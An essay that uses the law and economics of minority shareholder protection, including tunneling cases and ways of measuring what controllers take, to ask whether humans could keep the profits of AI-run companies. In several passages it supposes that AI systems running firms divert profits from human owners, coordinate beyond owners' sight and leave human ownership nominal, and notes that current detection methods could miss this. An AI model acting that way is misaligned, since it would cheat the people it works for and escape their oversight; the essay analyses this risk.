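# Minority Shareholder Protection as a Model for Human Ownership of AI-Run Companies

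## Owning shares without controlling the company

Minority shareholder protection is the part of company law and financial practice that concerns people who own part of a company but do not run it. They depend on whoever runs it to pass on their share of the profits. Economists and lawyers have studied for decades how often this happens and what makes it more likely. Many people expect that humans would live on what they own if AI systems came to do most of the work and run most firms, and the subject also bears on whether humans could keep what they own.

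An older form of this expectation concerned robots. According to an article in IZA World of Labor, an online reference work in labour economics, workers could earn more from capital than from their jobs by owning part of the machines that replace them. Newer versions assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any job a person can. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a rough guess of about one in three for the chance that human wages crash below subsistence within 20 years, but notes that people could still live on dividends, welfare or charity. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think that full automation will probably make inequality grow without end, with the descendants of today's most patient AI investors at the top.

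This is why some people propose spreading ownership more widely. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks these proposals by how much control over capital each would give ordinary people. A universal basic income gives them cash and leaves the capital with others. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, holds shares on their behalf. Universal basic capital gives each citizen assets of their own, perhaps a stake in an index fund, which holds shares in every company on a list. The common argument for going beyond cash is that a government might stop paying people whose work nobody needs. Trammell and Ho are not sure it would, since rich countries already support many people who do not work, especially the elderly.

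Shares remove some of that dependence but add another kind. They have value only while property law survives, as the essay *Give AIs a stake in the future* stresses, and only while whoever runs the company lets the profits reach its owners. Profits can be kept from the owners even when property law is intact.

### What a share gives its owner

A company is a legal person that owns its buildings, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name. A share is a unit of ownership in the company, so someone with 10 of its 1,000 issued shares owns one per cent. That shareholder normally receives one per cent of any dividends, which are payments out of profit, and one per cent of the price if a buyer takes over the whole company. Shareholders can normally also vote, most importantly to elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves large decisions.

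Economists call the claim on dividends and sale value *cash-flow rights*. The power to decide what the company does, usually through votes, they call *control rights*. With one vote on every share the two start out equal, but a company can also issue some shares with ten votes and others with one vote or none. Londero, in *How Are Shareholder Rights Evolving*, reports that 60% of the countries that the OECD follows now allow shares with different voting power, against 44% in 2020. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.)

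A shareholder's voting power can match their ownership stake or far exceed it. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998) found in *Corporate Ownership Around the World* that in the mid-1990s Bill Gates had 23.7% of both the shares and the votes in Microsoft. Peter Munk, the founder of the mining company Barrick Gold, had 79.7% of the votes in Horsham, the listed holding company through which he held his stake in Barrick, but only 7.3% of its capital. Munk could settle almost any question at Horsham by himself, yet he bore only about seven cents of each dollar the company lost through his decisions.

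### Why a shareholder has no promise of payment

A lender also puts money into a company, but the loan contract fixes the interest and the repayment date, and the lender can sue if the money is not paid. Bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, often come with covenants, which are clauses that restrict what the borrower may do. According to the OECD's *Global public markets and corporate ownership*, some covenants set conditions for paying dividends. Such conditions make sense for bondholders because money paid to shareholders can no longer be used to repay a bond.

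A shareholder has no such contract. The board decides whether and when to pay dividends, and a company that pays none usually breaks no promise. Shareholders own whatever is left after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Suppose interest is 30 a year. If the company has 130 left after its other costs, the shareholders have a claim to 100. If it has 40 left, their claim is 10, and if it has 25, they get nothing and the lenders are not paid in full.

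People accept these terms because the remainder has no upper limit. If the same company one day had 3,000 left, its lenders would still get 30. Companies want money on these terms when they cannot honestly promise anything firmer. A firm with a short record, unsteady income and no collateral often cannot get a bank loan, and the OECD describes stock markets for small growth companies as an attempt to fill that gap.

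A loan to an AI company pays the same whether the company's profits double or grow a thousandfold, so people who hope to live on the output of an AI economy need shares if they want part of that growth. Shareholders have a claim on what remains after lenders are paid, and the size of that remainder depends on decisions that other people make. If a company pays its chief executive's cousin twice the going rate for office space, the lenders still receive what they are owed, but less is left for the shareholders, and no contract with them forbids the deal. Shareholders therefore have to rely on votes and on the general duties that the law imposes on those in charge.

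### Who controls listed companies

In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, which described large companies run by professional managers, with shares spread among small shareholders who were too many and too small to direct anything. Economists call such companies widely held, and for decades most economists considered them the norm.

Most large companies in the United States and Britain have no controlling shareholder, but this is less common in many other countries. La Porta and colleagues studied the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies. They traced the votes through any companies that owned shares until they reached a person, a family, a state or an institution with no controller of its own. They counted anyone with more than 20% of the votes as a controlling shareholder, because that is usually enough to direct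 a company in practice. They found that 36% of the companies were widely held, meaning they had no controlling shareholder, while families controlled 30% and states 18%. All 20 of the British companies were widely held, as were 18 of the 20 Japanese and 16 of the 20 American ones, but hardly any were in countries such as Argentina, Greece and Austria. Among smaller companies, worth a little over 500 million dollars, 24% were widely held and families controlled 45%.

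That sample was small and is now thirty years old. *Corporate Control Across the World* (Aminadav and Papaioannou, 2019) used a much larger one, 42,700 listed companies in 127 countries between 2007 and 2012, and found much the same geographic pattern. Fewer than 30% of listed companies had a controlling shareholder in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and a few other places. The share was about 47% in India, 78% in Indonesia and around 80% in Austria and Greece, and it passed 75% in several countries of Africa and Eastern Europe. So in many countries outside the English-speaking world, most listed companies have a controlling shareholder, but it is too strong to say that nearly all do. The share of state-controlled companies was close to zero in 18 countries, including the United States, and above 20% in 11, including China and Russia.

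The OECD has more recent figures, but they measure how concentrated ownership is. At the end of 2024, the three largest shareholders together owned more than half of the shares in 44% of the world's listed companies. The figure was 17% in the United States, 20% in Britain, 53% in Europe as a whole and 71% in Latin America. This is only limited evidence of who controls a company, because the three largest shareholders don't necessarily act together, and some are investment funds that don't want to run it.

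### Two kinds of conflict

In a widely held company, the managers make the decisions and the shareholders bear most of the cost. Managers may expand the business because they like running a big one, or fight off a takeover that would have paid the shareholders well. A holder of 0.01% of the shares has little reason to spend time stopping them. Modern corporate finance largely developed around this conflict between managers and scattered owners.

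A controlling shareholder makes that conflict milder. Someone with a third of the votes has good reason to watch the managers and the means to remove them. Often the controller and the managers are the same people. La Porta and colleagues found that a member of the controlling family held one of the top posts in at least 69% of the family-controlled companies in their sample. But the controller's power also lets it favour itself over the other shareholders, and three-quarters of the controlled companies had no other large shareholder to object. This is the conflict between a controller and the minority. "Minority" here means the shareholders who cannot direct the company, even if they hold 80% of its shares.

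La Porta and colleagues concluded that the conflict between controlling and minority shareholders is the main agency problem in large companies around the world. They inferred this from data on who controls each company, which do not record how much any controlling shareholder took.

The two conflicts also leave shareholders with different remedies. Scattered owners who dislike their managers can, at least in principle, vote in a new board or sell to a bidder who will install one. Neither works against a controller with most of the votes, because nobody can win the election or buy control without the controller's consent. Any protection for the minority must therefore come from something other than its own votes.

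Directors' legal duties provide part of minority shareholders' protection. In *Tunnelling*, Johnson, La Porta and colleagues (2000) identify two such duties that appear in every major legal system.

The *duty of care* requires a director to act as a reasonable and prudent person would in the same position. Courts usually apply it leniently. Under the business judgment rule, they give directors who had no conflict of interest the benefit of the doubt unless the person suing shows wilful wrongdoing or negligence.

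The *duty of loyalty* forbids insiders from profiting at the expense of the shareholders or the company, depending on which the law says they serve. It applies when insiders have a conflict of interest. The duty may prohibit a transaction altogether, or a court may examine whether the terms were fair.

A board that studies a new factory, builds it and loses money has probably met its duty of care. If it bought the factory from one of its own directors, the duty of loyalty also applies, and a court may want to know how the parties set the price. Most of the harm that controlling shareholders can do to minority shareholders involves conflicts of interest like this one. Johnson and colleagues add that the duty of care binds controlling shareholders only when they also sit on the board.

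### A company that earns 100

A hypothetical company earns 100 a year after paying its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes, and does not need to reinvest any of it. The controller owns 20 of its 100 shares, each with six votes. Outside investors own the other 80, each with one vote. The controller therefore casts 120 of the 200 votes, or 60%, but holds 20% of the cash-flow rights.

If the company pays out everything it earns as dividends, the controller receives 20 and the outsiders receive 80. The outsiders have a claim to that 80 but no power to make the company pay it. Even if they all attended the meeting and voted together, they would lose by 80 votes to 120. The controller appoints the board, which decides on dividends and on everything that happens to the money before it becomes profit.

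The controller has some interest in dividends because it receives a fifth of them. But if it receives one unit of the 100 some other way, it gives up only 0.2 in dividends, and the outsiders lose 0.8.

### Where humans and AI systems would fit

In the comparison with AI, humans correspond to the outsiders and AI systems to the controller. Through savings, pension funds or a scheme like universal basic capital, humans would own most of the shares in companies where AI systems make most of the decisions, and would have a claim to most of the profit.

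The comparison with minority shareholders is imperfect because an AI system that runs a company may own none of it, which makes it more like a hired manager than a controlling family. Shareholders with most of the votes can dismiss a manager, so on paper the conflict would be the first kind, between managers and owners. It would become the second kind, between controlling and minority shareholders, if the owners' votes stopped working. That could happen by design, since universal basic capital could consist of non-voting shares, as Trammell and Ho observe. It could also happen without any change in the law. The essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that investors already have little practical power over managers because they cannot see much of what happens inside a company. AI systems that work faster than their owners, know more and coordinate easily with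 one another would reduce that power further, until human ownership was nominal. The essay extrapolates from how investors and managers deal with each other now and offers no measurements, but it does explain how humans could hold 100% of the votes and still lack control, as minority shareholders do.

The controller in the example has some reason to pay dividends because it receives a fifth of them. An AI system without shares would also lack that reason. Human controllers may also restrain themselves because they want to sell more shares later or fear losing in court, and these reasons may or may not apply to an AI system.

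Human shareholders of AI-run companies may resemble today's minority shareholders, but this is still a hypothesis to be tested. If it is right, the arrangements that get outsiders their 80 today should do the same for human shareholders of AI-run companies. It fails to the extent that those arrangements work only because the controller needs other people's money or cannot defy a court.

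## How controllers take value out of a company

The controller of the company that earns 100 has only a fifth of the cash-flow rights, so it does better if it can take money out other than through dividends. Economists call the transfer of a company's assets or profits to those who control it *tunneling*. The word comes from the Czech Republic, where insiders stripped newly privatised companies in the 1990s as if carrying the contents out through an underground tunnel.

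Johnson and colleagues define tunneling narrowly. They exclude bad management, jobs for relatives and resistance to a good takeover offer, although these also cost shareholders money. They distinguish two forms of tunneling. In self-dealing, the controller is on both sides of a transaction and uses it to move resources out of the company. In the financial form, the controller gains a larger share of the company without moving its resources.

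In *Law and Tunneling*, Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello (2011) divide self-dealing further into taking current profits (cash flow tunneling) and taking the assets that produce them (asset tunneling). They call the financial form, in which the controller takes part of the other shareholders' ownership, equity tunneling. Their definition of tunneling also covers managers who own few or no shares, so it would fit an AI system that ran a company without owning any of it.

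### Goods and services at skewed prices

Suppose the controller also owns a supplier outright, and has the company pay it 30 for parts that cost 20 elsewhere. The company's profit drops from 100 to 90. The controller loses 2 in dividends and gains 10 through the supplier, while the outside shareholders lose 8. The company could also sell its products too cheaply to a business the controller owns. The price that one related company charges another is called a *transfer price*.

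Outsiders see only a company with rather low profits. *Unbundling and Measuring Tunneling* (Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello, 2014) shows that if the controller diverts a quarter of the profit every year and investors expect this to continue, reported profit and the share price both fall by a quarter, so the price-to-earnings ratio looks normal. Profit is low compared with the company's assets, but this is also true of badly run companies. Diversion is easier to detect when a company sells a commodity, because its revenue can be compared with world prices. In 1996 the Russian oil company Yukos reported revenue of $8.60 a barrel, about $4 less than world prices implied.

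Two minority shareholders of Marcilli, an Italian machinery maker, went to court over transfer prices. They owned 49% of the company, and Sarcem, a Swiss company in the same trade, owned the other 51%. They alleged that Sarcem made Marcilli export only through Sarcem, marked up the machines heavily, sold them under its own trademark, overcharged Marcilli for trade fairs and paid Marcilli late. Italian law did not let them bring a derivative suit, which is a claim that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. Because they could not seek damages without Sarcem's consent, they asked a court to inspect the company.

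The court declined to appoint an investigator. It held that Sarcem's influence was consistent with a group-wide policy, and that Marcilli's president, who also ran Sarcem, owed his duty to the group. The rules on conflicts of interest did not apply, because they covered only formal decisions by the board or the shareholders' meeting, and Sarcem had set these prices in day-to-day business. The court never examined whether the prices were fair.

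### Assets at skewed prices

A controller who skews prices takes profit year by year and can stop at any time. Selling a factory too cheaply gives away all its future profits at once, and may also make the remaining factories less useful. In 2001 Gazprom, the Russian gas company, sold a 32% stake in a large gas producer to Itera, a private company, for $1,200. Gazprom's auditor later valued the stake at $400 million, but could not determine whether Gazprom's managers stood to gain from Itera.

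A company's accounts can look healthy after a sale like this. The asset and the profit it earned are both gone, so the return on the remaining assets may be as good as before. But investors who fear another such sale will pay less for the shares, even while the company stays profitable.

A controller can also take value out by selling assets to the company for more than they are worth. In 1986 Coca-Cola sold 51% of its main American bottler, Coca-Cola Enterprises, to the public, kept the rest, and then sold the bottler a series of bottling businesses. Atanasov and colleagues compared the bottler's accounts for 1987 to 1996 with those of four competitors, and found that it earned 5.7% a year on its assets, against 10.5% for the others. They estimate that it paid nearly twice what the businesses were worth. Because accountants record an asset at the price paid, the excess stayed on the books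 as "franchise rights" and overstated the bottler's assets.

The comparison has limits, because three of the four competitors bottled Pepsi and a company that overpaid by honest mistake would have similar accounts. But Coca-Cola, the seller, was also the bottler's largest shareholder, and most of the bottler's directors had ties to one company or the other. There was no sign in the figures that Coca-Cola had also overcharged for syrup. Shareholders sued over one purchase and settled for very little, and a court dismissed a later suit on procedural grounds.

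### Loans and guarantees

A company's loan to its controller can harm the other shareholders in several ways. If the company lends 100 at 2% when a bank would charge 8%, it gives up 6 a year in interest. If the loan is large, the company may have to pass up good investments or borrow the money back at a higher rate. And if the controller repays only when business is good, the other shareholders bear the loss when it is bad. Bernard Ebbers, who ran the telecoms company WorldCom, borrowed $415 million from it while it was failing. In China, such loans appear to have been a major form of tunneling.

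Outsiders may learn that a loan exists without learning its terms. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had earlier sold 42% of a pipeline subsidiary to the public. The subsidiary reported owing Enron $59 million but disclosed interest rates, ranging from 9% to 12%, for only $6 million of that debt. At the same time, the subsidiary had advanced Enron $7 million interest-free.

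When a company guarantees its controller's debt, it promises to pay the lender if the controller doesn't. No money moves at first, but the company bears a risk that an unrelated company would charge to take on. The French firm Flambo allegedly went further with Barro, a Belgian company it controlled. Barro's minority shareholders said Flambo tried to pledge the whole of Barro as security for its own debts. They also alleged that Flambo took a substantial sum from Barro's accounts and did not repay it, made Barro buy all the new shares in a Flambo share issue, diverted a contract with Rank Xerox to itself, and used Barro's utilities for free.

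Belgium had no statute on dealings within a group of companies, so the court applied the business judgment rule. It found that Flambo had acted in the interest of the group as a whole, and held that a subsidiary may support its parent as long as the subsidiary is not in danger of bankruptcy. That test mostly protects lenders rather than shareholders. The court forbade further transfers without court review, but ordered no compensation for the earlier ones and left Barro's board in place.

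### Pay and perks

Controllers who run the company themselves can also take money out by overpaying themselves as executives. In the United States this is one of the more visible ways to do it, because companies must publish what their top executives earn, but it is much harder for outsiders to judge what an executive's work is worth.

Sardar Biglari, who runs the American restaurant company Biglari Holdings, had a pay plan that gave him $900,000 a year plus a quarter of any growth in the company's book value above 6%, up to $10 million. Book value is assets minus debts, as recorded in the accounts. If it grew by 14%, his bonus would be 2% of the starting book value, or about one dollar for every six that stayed in the company. Atanasov and colleagues think he could also earn the bonus by having the company sell new shares, since that raises total book value. Fewer than 30% of the other shareholders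 approved his pay in a 2013 vote, but the board kept the plan. Bernard Black, one of Atanasov's co-authors, was an expert witness for shareholders who sued Biglari, so this is partly one side's account.

Some perks never appear in the published figures. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleged that the chief executive of the restaurant chain Buca had the company reimburse nearly $850,000 of personal spending, including family wedding costs and dog kennels. The company settled the case.

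### Taking the company's opportunities

A controller can take a profitable project before it belongs to the company. The Peronnet family controlled SARL Peronnet, a French company that needed a warehouse. The family set up a second company, which it owned alone. That company bought land, borrowed money, built the warehouse and leased it to SARL Peronnet, then used the rent to repay the loan. SAICO, a minority shareholder, sued, arguing that the opportunity to build the warehouse had belonged to SARL Peronnet.

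SAICO lost. The court reasoned that SARL Peronnet's sales had grown, so renting the warehouse was not against the company's interest, and that SAICO had also benefited from the growth. It concluded that the family had not acted solely to benefit itself and that the deal had a legitimate business purpose, which was enough under French law. The court did not ask whether the rent was fair or why SARL Peronnet had not built the warehouse itself.

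According to Johnson and colleagues, American and British courts would be very suspicious of such a deal unless the family could show an independent valuation or the approval of independent directors. But similar deals exist in the United States. The retailer Williams-Sonoma leased a warehouse in Memphis from a partnership of its chief executive and a former director, who had financed the building with $9.2 million of bonds. Atanasov and colleagues calculate that the company would pay more than $15 million in rent, plus interest, over the life of the bonds, after which the partners would own the building outright. The company disclosed the lease every year, but its shareholders never voted on it.

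A lost opportunity is even harder to trace than a skewed price, because the accounts show no entry for a project that the company never started. *The Agency Costs of Controlling Shareholders* argues that a controller with several businesses can shift value between them without any self-dealing. For example, a controller who owns 20% of one company and all of its competitor might keep the first company out of a market that the competitor wants, leaving no transaction for a court to examine.

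### Selling new shares cheaply

The financial channels increase the controller's share of the company's assets while leaving those assets in the company. The most common example is dilution. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 and has 100 shares, each worth 10. It sells the controller 100 new shares at 2 each, raising 200. The company is now worth 1,200 and has 200 shares, so each is worth 6. Every old share has lost 4 in value, although the company has more money than before.

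If the controller held 20 of the old shares, it loses 80 on those. But it paid 200 for new shares that are worth 600, so its net gain is 320. The outsiders lose 4 on each of their 80 shares, or 320 in total, which equals the controller's gain. Their part of any future dividends falls from 80% to 40%.

In general, if there are N old shares worth P each and the company sells M new ones at a price p, every share is then worth

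(N × P + M × p) / (N + M).

The old shares lose value whenever p is below P, and they lose more the larger the issue. A low price is harmless if all shareholders can buy in proportion to their holdings. In the example, a shareholder who buys one new share at 2 for each old one is no worse off, because the two shares are together worth 12. Many countries therefore give existing shareholders a *preemptive right* to buy new shares before anyone else, but American company law does not require one.

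Controllers have found ways around this right. One German company avoided it by issuing shares in exchange for assets instead of cash. In 2013 Biglari Holdings offered all its shareholders one new share for every five they held, at 38% below the market price. Anyone who did not buy would lose about 6% of the value of their shares. The company had earlier merged every 20 shares into one, so a person who once held 80 shares now had four, too few for a single new share. Shareholders sued to block the offer and failed.

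Even a sale of new shares at the market price can dilute outsiders. If they expect tunneling, shares that would be worth 10 under an honest controller might trade at 7. If the controller buys 100 new shares at 7, the formula gives a value of 8.5 per share, so the outsiders lose 1.5 per share.

Some deals use several channels. The American investor Ronald Perelman controlled both M&F Worldwide and the film camera maker Panavision. M&F paid him $128 million in cash and new M&F shares for his Panavision stake, which had a market value of $30 million. M&F overpaid for the stake, and the new shares raised Perelman's holding in M&F from 35% to 53%. Stock exchange rules required a shareholder vote to issue that many ordinary shares, so M&F issued preferred shares with nearly the same terms. A court reversed the deal, but Atanasov and colleagues describe the reversal as a rare exception.

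### Buying shares from the other owners

The controller can also increase its stake by buying shares from the other shareholders, and it profits if it knows more than they do. In insider trading, it buys before good news becomes public, at a price the sellers would have refused had they known the news. The company's assets and accounts do not change. Insider trading is illegal in most rich countries, but some forms are hard to catch, and an insider who had planned to sell can legally cancel the sale because good news is coming.

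Creeping acquisition means buying shares gradually instead of making one open offer to everybody. The controller can buy when the price is low, and does not have to name a single price that would persuade all the owners. The controller may even help to keep the price low. From 1995 Gazprom had the right to buy any of its shares that came onto the market, and could refuse to register a buyer it had not approved. These powers held down the share price, so the company and its insiders could buy cheaply. Once the controller's stake is large enough, it may be able to force the remaining owners to sell, which is called a freeze-out.

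Volkswagen owned 75% of the German carmaker Audi when it bought a small shareholder's stake for 145 Deutschmarks a share, a price based on Volkswagen's own valuation. Two weeks later it paid 220 marks a share to the British-Israeli Bank, which held 14% of Audi. The small shareholder complained, but the German Supreme Court refused to hear the case, saying that a controlling shareholder owed the minority no duty of good faith or loyalty. The court also accepted that Volkswagen did not have to reveal its talks with the bank, since doing so might have affected the value of Volkswagen's own shares. The small shareholder sold without knowing about the talks, though the bank may have got more because its stake was large.

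### Why much of this is legal

Theft and fraud are illegal everywhere, but the deals in these cases were harder to judge. Companies need warehouses, exporters and loans, and a deal that meets a real need can still have an unfair price. A court that considers only the deal's purpose will let it stand.

Johnson and colleagues argue that courts in civil law countries, such as France, Italy and Germany, are more likely to look only at a deal's purpose and not at its fairness. Judges there rely mainly on written codes. These systems aim to let companies know in advance what the law allows, but insiders can then design an unfair deal that obeys every written rule. Civil law courts also demand more proof from whoever sues, and give more weight to the interests of workers, creditors or the wider group of companies. In common law countries, such as Britain and the United States, judges develop the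 law through their decisions and can ask whether a deal was fair even if no statute covers it. American drafters wrote the duty of loyalty into Japanese company law after the Second World War, but the statute alone was not enough, because Japanese courts avoided any detailed analysis of conflicts of interest.

Legal experts regard the European cases as typical of their countries, but a handful of cases cannot show how often such claims fail. Conac, Enriques and Gelter (2007), in *Constraining Dominant Shareholders' Self-Dealing*, argue that a debate dominated by English-speaking scholars has overlooked several remedies in these countries, including Germany's ban on concealed distributions (payments to a shareholder disguised as ordinary business) and the role of minority shareholders in French prosecutions for misuse of company assets.

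American courts also do not always review whether the price of a deal between a company and an insider was fair. According to Atanasov and colleagues, such a deal is usually lawful once directors with no stake in it have approved it. An ordinary recurring deal approved this way is practically immune to a fairness challenge, and they know of no such challenge that has succeeded. They rate American protection as reasonably strong against dilution and freeze-outs, but weak against skewed prices for goods and assets.

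When the law closes one channel, a controller can look for another that is still open. Bulgaria changed its law to let minority shareholders take part equally in new share issues, which had previously diluted them severely. *How Does Law Affect Finance* (Atanasov, Black and colleagues, 2006) found that share prices then rose sharply, relative to assets, at the companies where the risk of tunneling had been highest. But return on assets fell at companies with a high risk of equity tunneling, which suggests that their controllers had partly switched to taking the companies' profits.

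## Measuring how much controllers take

Controllers can keep only what outsiders cannot prove in court that they took, as Dyck and Zingales (2002) point out in *Private Benefits of Control*, so nobody can measure the amounts directly. Economists infer these amounts from the price of control, the price of votes, and profits that fall short of what a company should have earned.

The first two methods estimate the *private benefits of control*, which are everything a controller gains from control that other shareholders do not share. These include tunneled money and benefits such as prestige.

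### The price of a controlling block

The economists Michael Barclay and Clifford Holderness introduced the first method in 1989, using private sales of large blocks of shares in listed companies. The buyer of a controlling block pays for the dividends and for whatever else control brings, while people who buy a few shares on the stock exchange pay only for the dividends. The difference in price per share should therefore show what the other benefits of control are worth to the buyer.

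Suppose a company has 100 shares, which trade at 10 once the market knows who the new controller is. The buyer paid 13 each for 40 of them, or 120 more than their market price. The whole company has a market value of 1,000, so the private benefits come to 12% of it. In general:

private benefits as a share of equity value = block's share of the equity × (block price − market price) / market price

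If the controller will take the whole 120 from the company and none of it is wasted in the process, the company is really worth 1,120 and the controller takes about 11% of it.

In January 1999 the Ofer brothers bought 53% of Israel Corporation for 508 shekels a share, and the market price after the announcement was 363. They paid a 40% premium on 53% of the equity, which puts the value of control at 21% of the equity's market value.

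Dyck and Zingales collected 412 such sales in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. They kept only deals that raised the buyer's stake from below 20% to above 20%, and left out those where the law tied the block price to the price for other shareholders. On average, control was worth 14% of the equity if each country counts equally, and 10% if each deal does. Country averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. Control was worth more than 25% in ten countries, including Italy, Israel, Mexico and the Czech Republic, and 3% or less in 14, including the United States, Britain and France. Some countries had only two or three deals, so their averages are rough. The final version (Dyck and Zingales 2004) has 393 sales and the same average and range.

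A block premium may also mean that the buyer paid too much. If so, the buyer's own share price should fall when it announces the deal, but the shares of 125 listed buyers rose by a statistically insignificant 0.5% on average. Foreign buyers also paid less when they came from countries with stronger shareholder rights, as one would expect if the premium reflects what a buyer can take, because stricter rules at home may limit how much these buyers can take.

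The simple formula is exact only if buyers compete until the price includes everything that control is worth to the winner. Otherwise, the method estimates

λB_b + (1 − λ)B_s − α(1 − λ)(Y_b − Y_s)

where B_b and B_s are the private benefits of the buyer and the seller, Y_b and Y_s are the company's value to ordinary shareholders under each of them, α is the block's share of the equity, and λ is the seller's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. Suppose control brings either party 100, and the company is worth 900 to its shareholders under the seller and 1,000 under the buyer. A 40% block is then worth 460 to the seller and 500 to the buyer. If they agree on 480, the buyer has paid 80 above the market value of 400, and the method understates the true benefits by 20. Dyck and Zingales estimate that sellers get about two-thirds of the gains from a deal. Correcting for this raises the American figure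 from 1.8% to 3.5% but hardly changes the ranking of countries.

### What the premium leaves out

Some private benefits do not harm minority shareholders. A controller may enjoy running a famous company, or learn of an opportunity that the company could not have used. Dyck and Zingales therefore avoid saying whether large private benefits are bad. A buyer can also pay a premium for a large block of shares and still make the other shareholders better off. Barclay and Holderness (1991), in *Negotiated Block Trades and Corporate Control*, found that when a large block was sold without a full takeover, the share price rose by an average of 5.6% more than expected. The chief executive left within a year at a third of these companies.

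The premium can also understate the harm because it measures the controller's gain, not the minority's loss. If a controller shuts a profitable factory to help another of its businesses, the company may lose 100 while the controller gains only 30. *The Determinants of the Block Premium and of Private Benefits of Control* (Albuquerque and Schroth, 2009) estimates a model of block sales and finds both this kind of waste and value created by controllers. It estimates private benefits at 3% of the company's market value. The model also accounts for blocks that sell below the market price, which the simple method would treat as a negative benefit.

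Another problem is which sales to count. Nicodano and Sembenelli (2004) criticise averaging premiums over all blocks above a fixed size, such as 5% of the votes, and assuming that one shareholder gets all the benefits. Companies whose controllers never sell do not appear in the data. An AI system that ran a company without owning shares would have no block to sell, so this method could not detect anything it took.

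Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, studied sales between 1999 and 2007 and again found that stronger investor protection was linked to lower private benefits. They also found that private benefits had fallen significantly over time.

### The price of a vote

The second method compares the prices of a company's shares that pay the same dividends but carry different voting rights. If the shares with votes trade at 11 and those without at 10, investors are paying 1 for a vote. Small shareholders cannot use a vote to take anything from the company, but they pay for it because a bidder who needs it to win control might one day offer more for it. In earlier work on American companies, Zingales found that this price gap was usually very small but rose sharply when rivals fought for control.

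To work out the value of control from the price of a vote, a researcher has to estimate how likely a fight for control is and how much the votes would matter in it. In the company that earns 100, the controller has 60% of the votes, so no bidder would ever need the outsiders' votes, and those votes could be almost worthless however much the controller took.

The economist Tatiana Nenova used vote prices to estimate the value of control in 18 countries. Dyck and Zingales compared her figures with their own, which they based on block sales. The two methods gave the same results for the United States, Switzerland and Germany, and the correlation across countries was 0.59. But Nenova put the value of control at 23% of equity in both Brazil and Australia, while block sales implied 65% in Brazil and 2% in Australia.

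Dyck and Zingales think the difference comes mostly from which companies have two classes of shares. Companies are more likely to issue two classes when control is valuable. In Brazil 59% of listed companies had two traded classes, but in Australia only 1% did, and those were probably not typical. The proportion of such companies in each country explains 76% of the difference between the two sets of estimates.

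A 2021 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School site, makes the more basic objection that the premium arises because large shareholders influence who gets control, not because they exercise control themselves. If so, the premium is unrelated to anyone's voting power and can even be negative, so it does not show what votes are worth to a large shareholder.

### Tracing a profit shock through a business group

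The third method is to look for the missing money directly. Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002) applied it in *Ferreting Out Tunneling* to business groups in India, where one family often controls many separately listed companies but owns a large stake in only a few.

Suppose a family owns 10% of a steel company and 60% of a cement company. Steel prices rise, and the steel company should earn 100 more. The family would get 10 as dividends, but 60 if it could move the whole amount to the cement company. If it moves 30, the steel company reports only 70 more. The cement company reports 30 more, although nothing has changed in the cement industry. When cement prices rise, the family has no reason to move the gain to the steel company. Companies where the family has few cash-flow rights should therefore report less of a profit shock than they would otherwise, and part of the shock should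 appear in companies where it has many.

To find the shocks, Bertrand and colleagues calculated the average return on assets in each industry and year, leaving out the company under study. If other steel companies earned 12% on their assets, a steel company with assets of 1,000 would be predicted to earn 120. They compared these predictions with reported profits, using 18,600 annual observations of Indian companies from 1989 to 1999, about 7,500 of them from group companies.

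For each additional rupee of profit predicted from industry results, companies outside groups reported about 1.05 rupees more, while group companies reported only 0.75 more. Among group companies, reported profits followed the industry more closely where directors owned more shares, which the study used as a proxy for the family's cash-flow rights. Group companies also gained when other companies in their group had a good year. Bertrand and colleagues estimate that about 61% of the missing money reappeared in other group companies. The rest may have gone to waste or to private companies outside the data.

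When a company where directors owned little had a good year, the rest of its group tended to gain too, while good years at companies where directors owned more mostly had no such effect. This counts against the idea that group companies were simply insuring one another, since insurance should work in both directions. The evidence on where the money ended up is weaker. The company with the highest directors' stake in each group seemed to gain most, but the difference was not statistically significant.

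The gap appeared in items such as interest and written-off bad debts, not in operating profit, which is sales minus materials, energy and wages. Skewed transfer prices would have reduced operating profit, so Bertrand and colleagues concluded that Indian groups did not mainly use them.

The method depends on other companies' reported profits. If every company in an industry diverted the same share of its profits, each would match the average, and the method would not detect the diversion. This could happen if similar AI systems ran most of the companies in an industry.

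### The dispute over the Indian result

*A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups* (Siegel and Choudhury, 2012) found several problems with the Indian study. The study's database had dropped companies that later failed. Including these and other missing companies brought the total to over 47,000 observations for the same years. Few companies had reported who owned their shares, and many of those that did reported it for only one year.

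Siegel and Choudhury also object that the original study estimated its uncertainty as if each year's result for a company were independent, although a company that does badly one year is more likely to do badly the next. On data from 1989 to 2008, the original approach gave a gap of 0.29 rupee between group and other companies, almost the same as before, with a standard error of 0.015. When they allowed for the links between years and for the greater variation in large companies' profits, the gap was still about 0.29, but the standard error was also about 0.29, so the true gap could be zero or twice as large. This removes the strong evidence for tunneling but does not show that the groups were honest.

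Their other argument is that group companies do different work. Companies outside groups more often resell finished goods, while group companies make complicated products, so their costs rise more in a good year. For example, from 2002 to 2004 the group company Himadri made a profit of 4% to 5% of sales, while Gujarat NRE Coke, a company in the same industry but outside any group, made 17% to 47%. Himadri made a wider range of products and spent 5% to 7% of its sales on energy, against 1% or less at Gujarat NRE Coke. Energy therefore explains only a small part of the difference in profit.

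Higher costs could also explain why the gap lay outside operating profit, since the items there presumably include marketing and repairs, on which group companies spent more in good years. Energy costs cannot explain it, because the original study had already subtracted them in calculating operating profit, where it found no gap. Siegel and Choudhury accept that some groups take money from their shareholders, and that groups might hide tunneling in their costs, but they consider honest spending the simpler explanation.

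They also reran the test on directors' shareholdings and found the opposite, that group companies' profits followed the industry less closely where directors owned more. They advise caution because the ownership data were so poor. The 30% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of what Indian controllers took.

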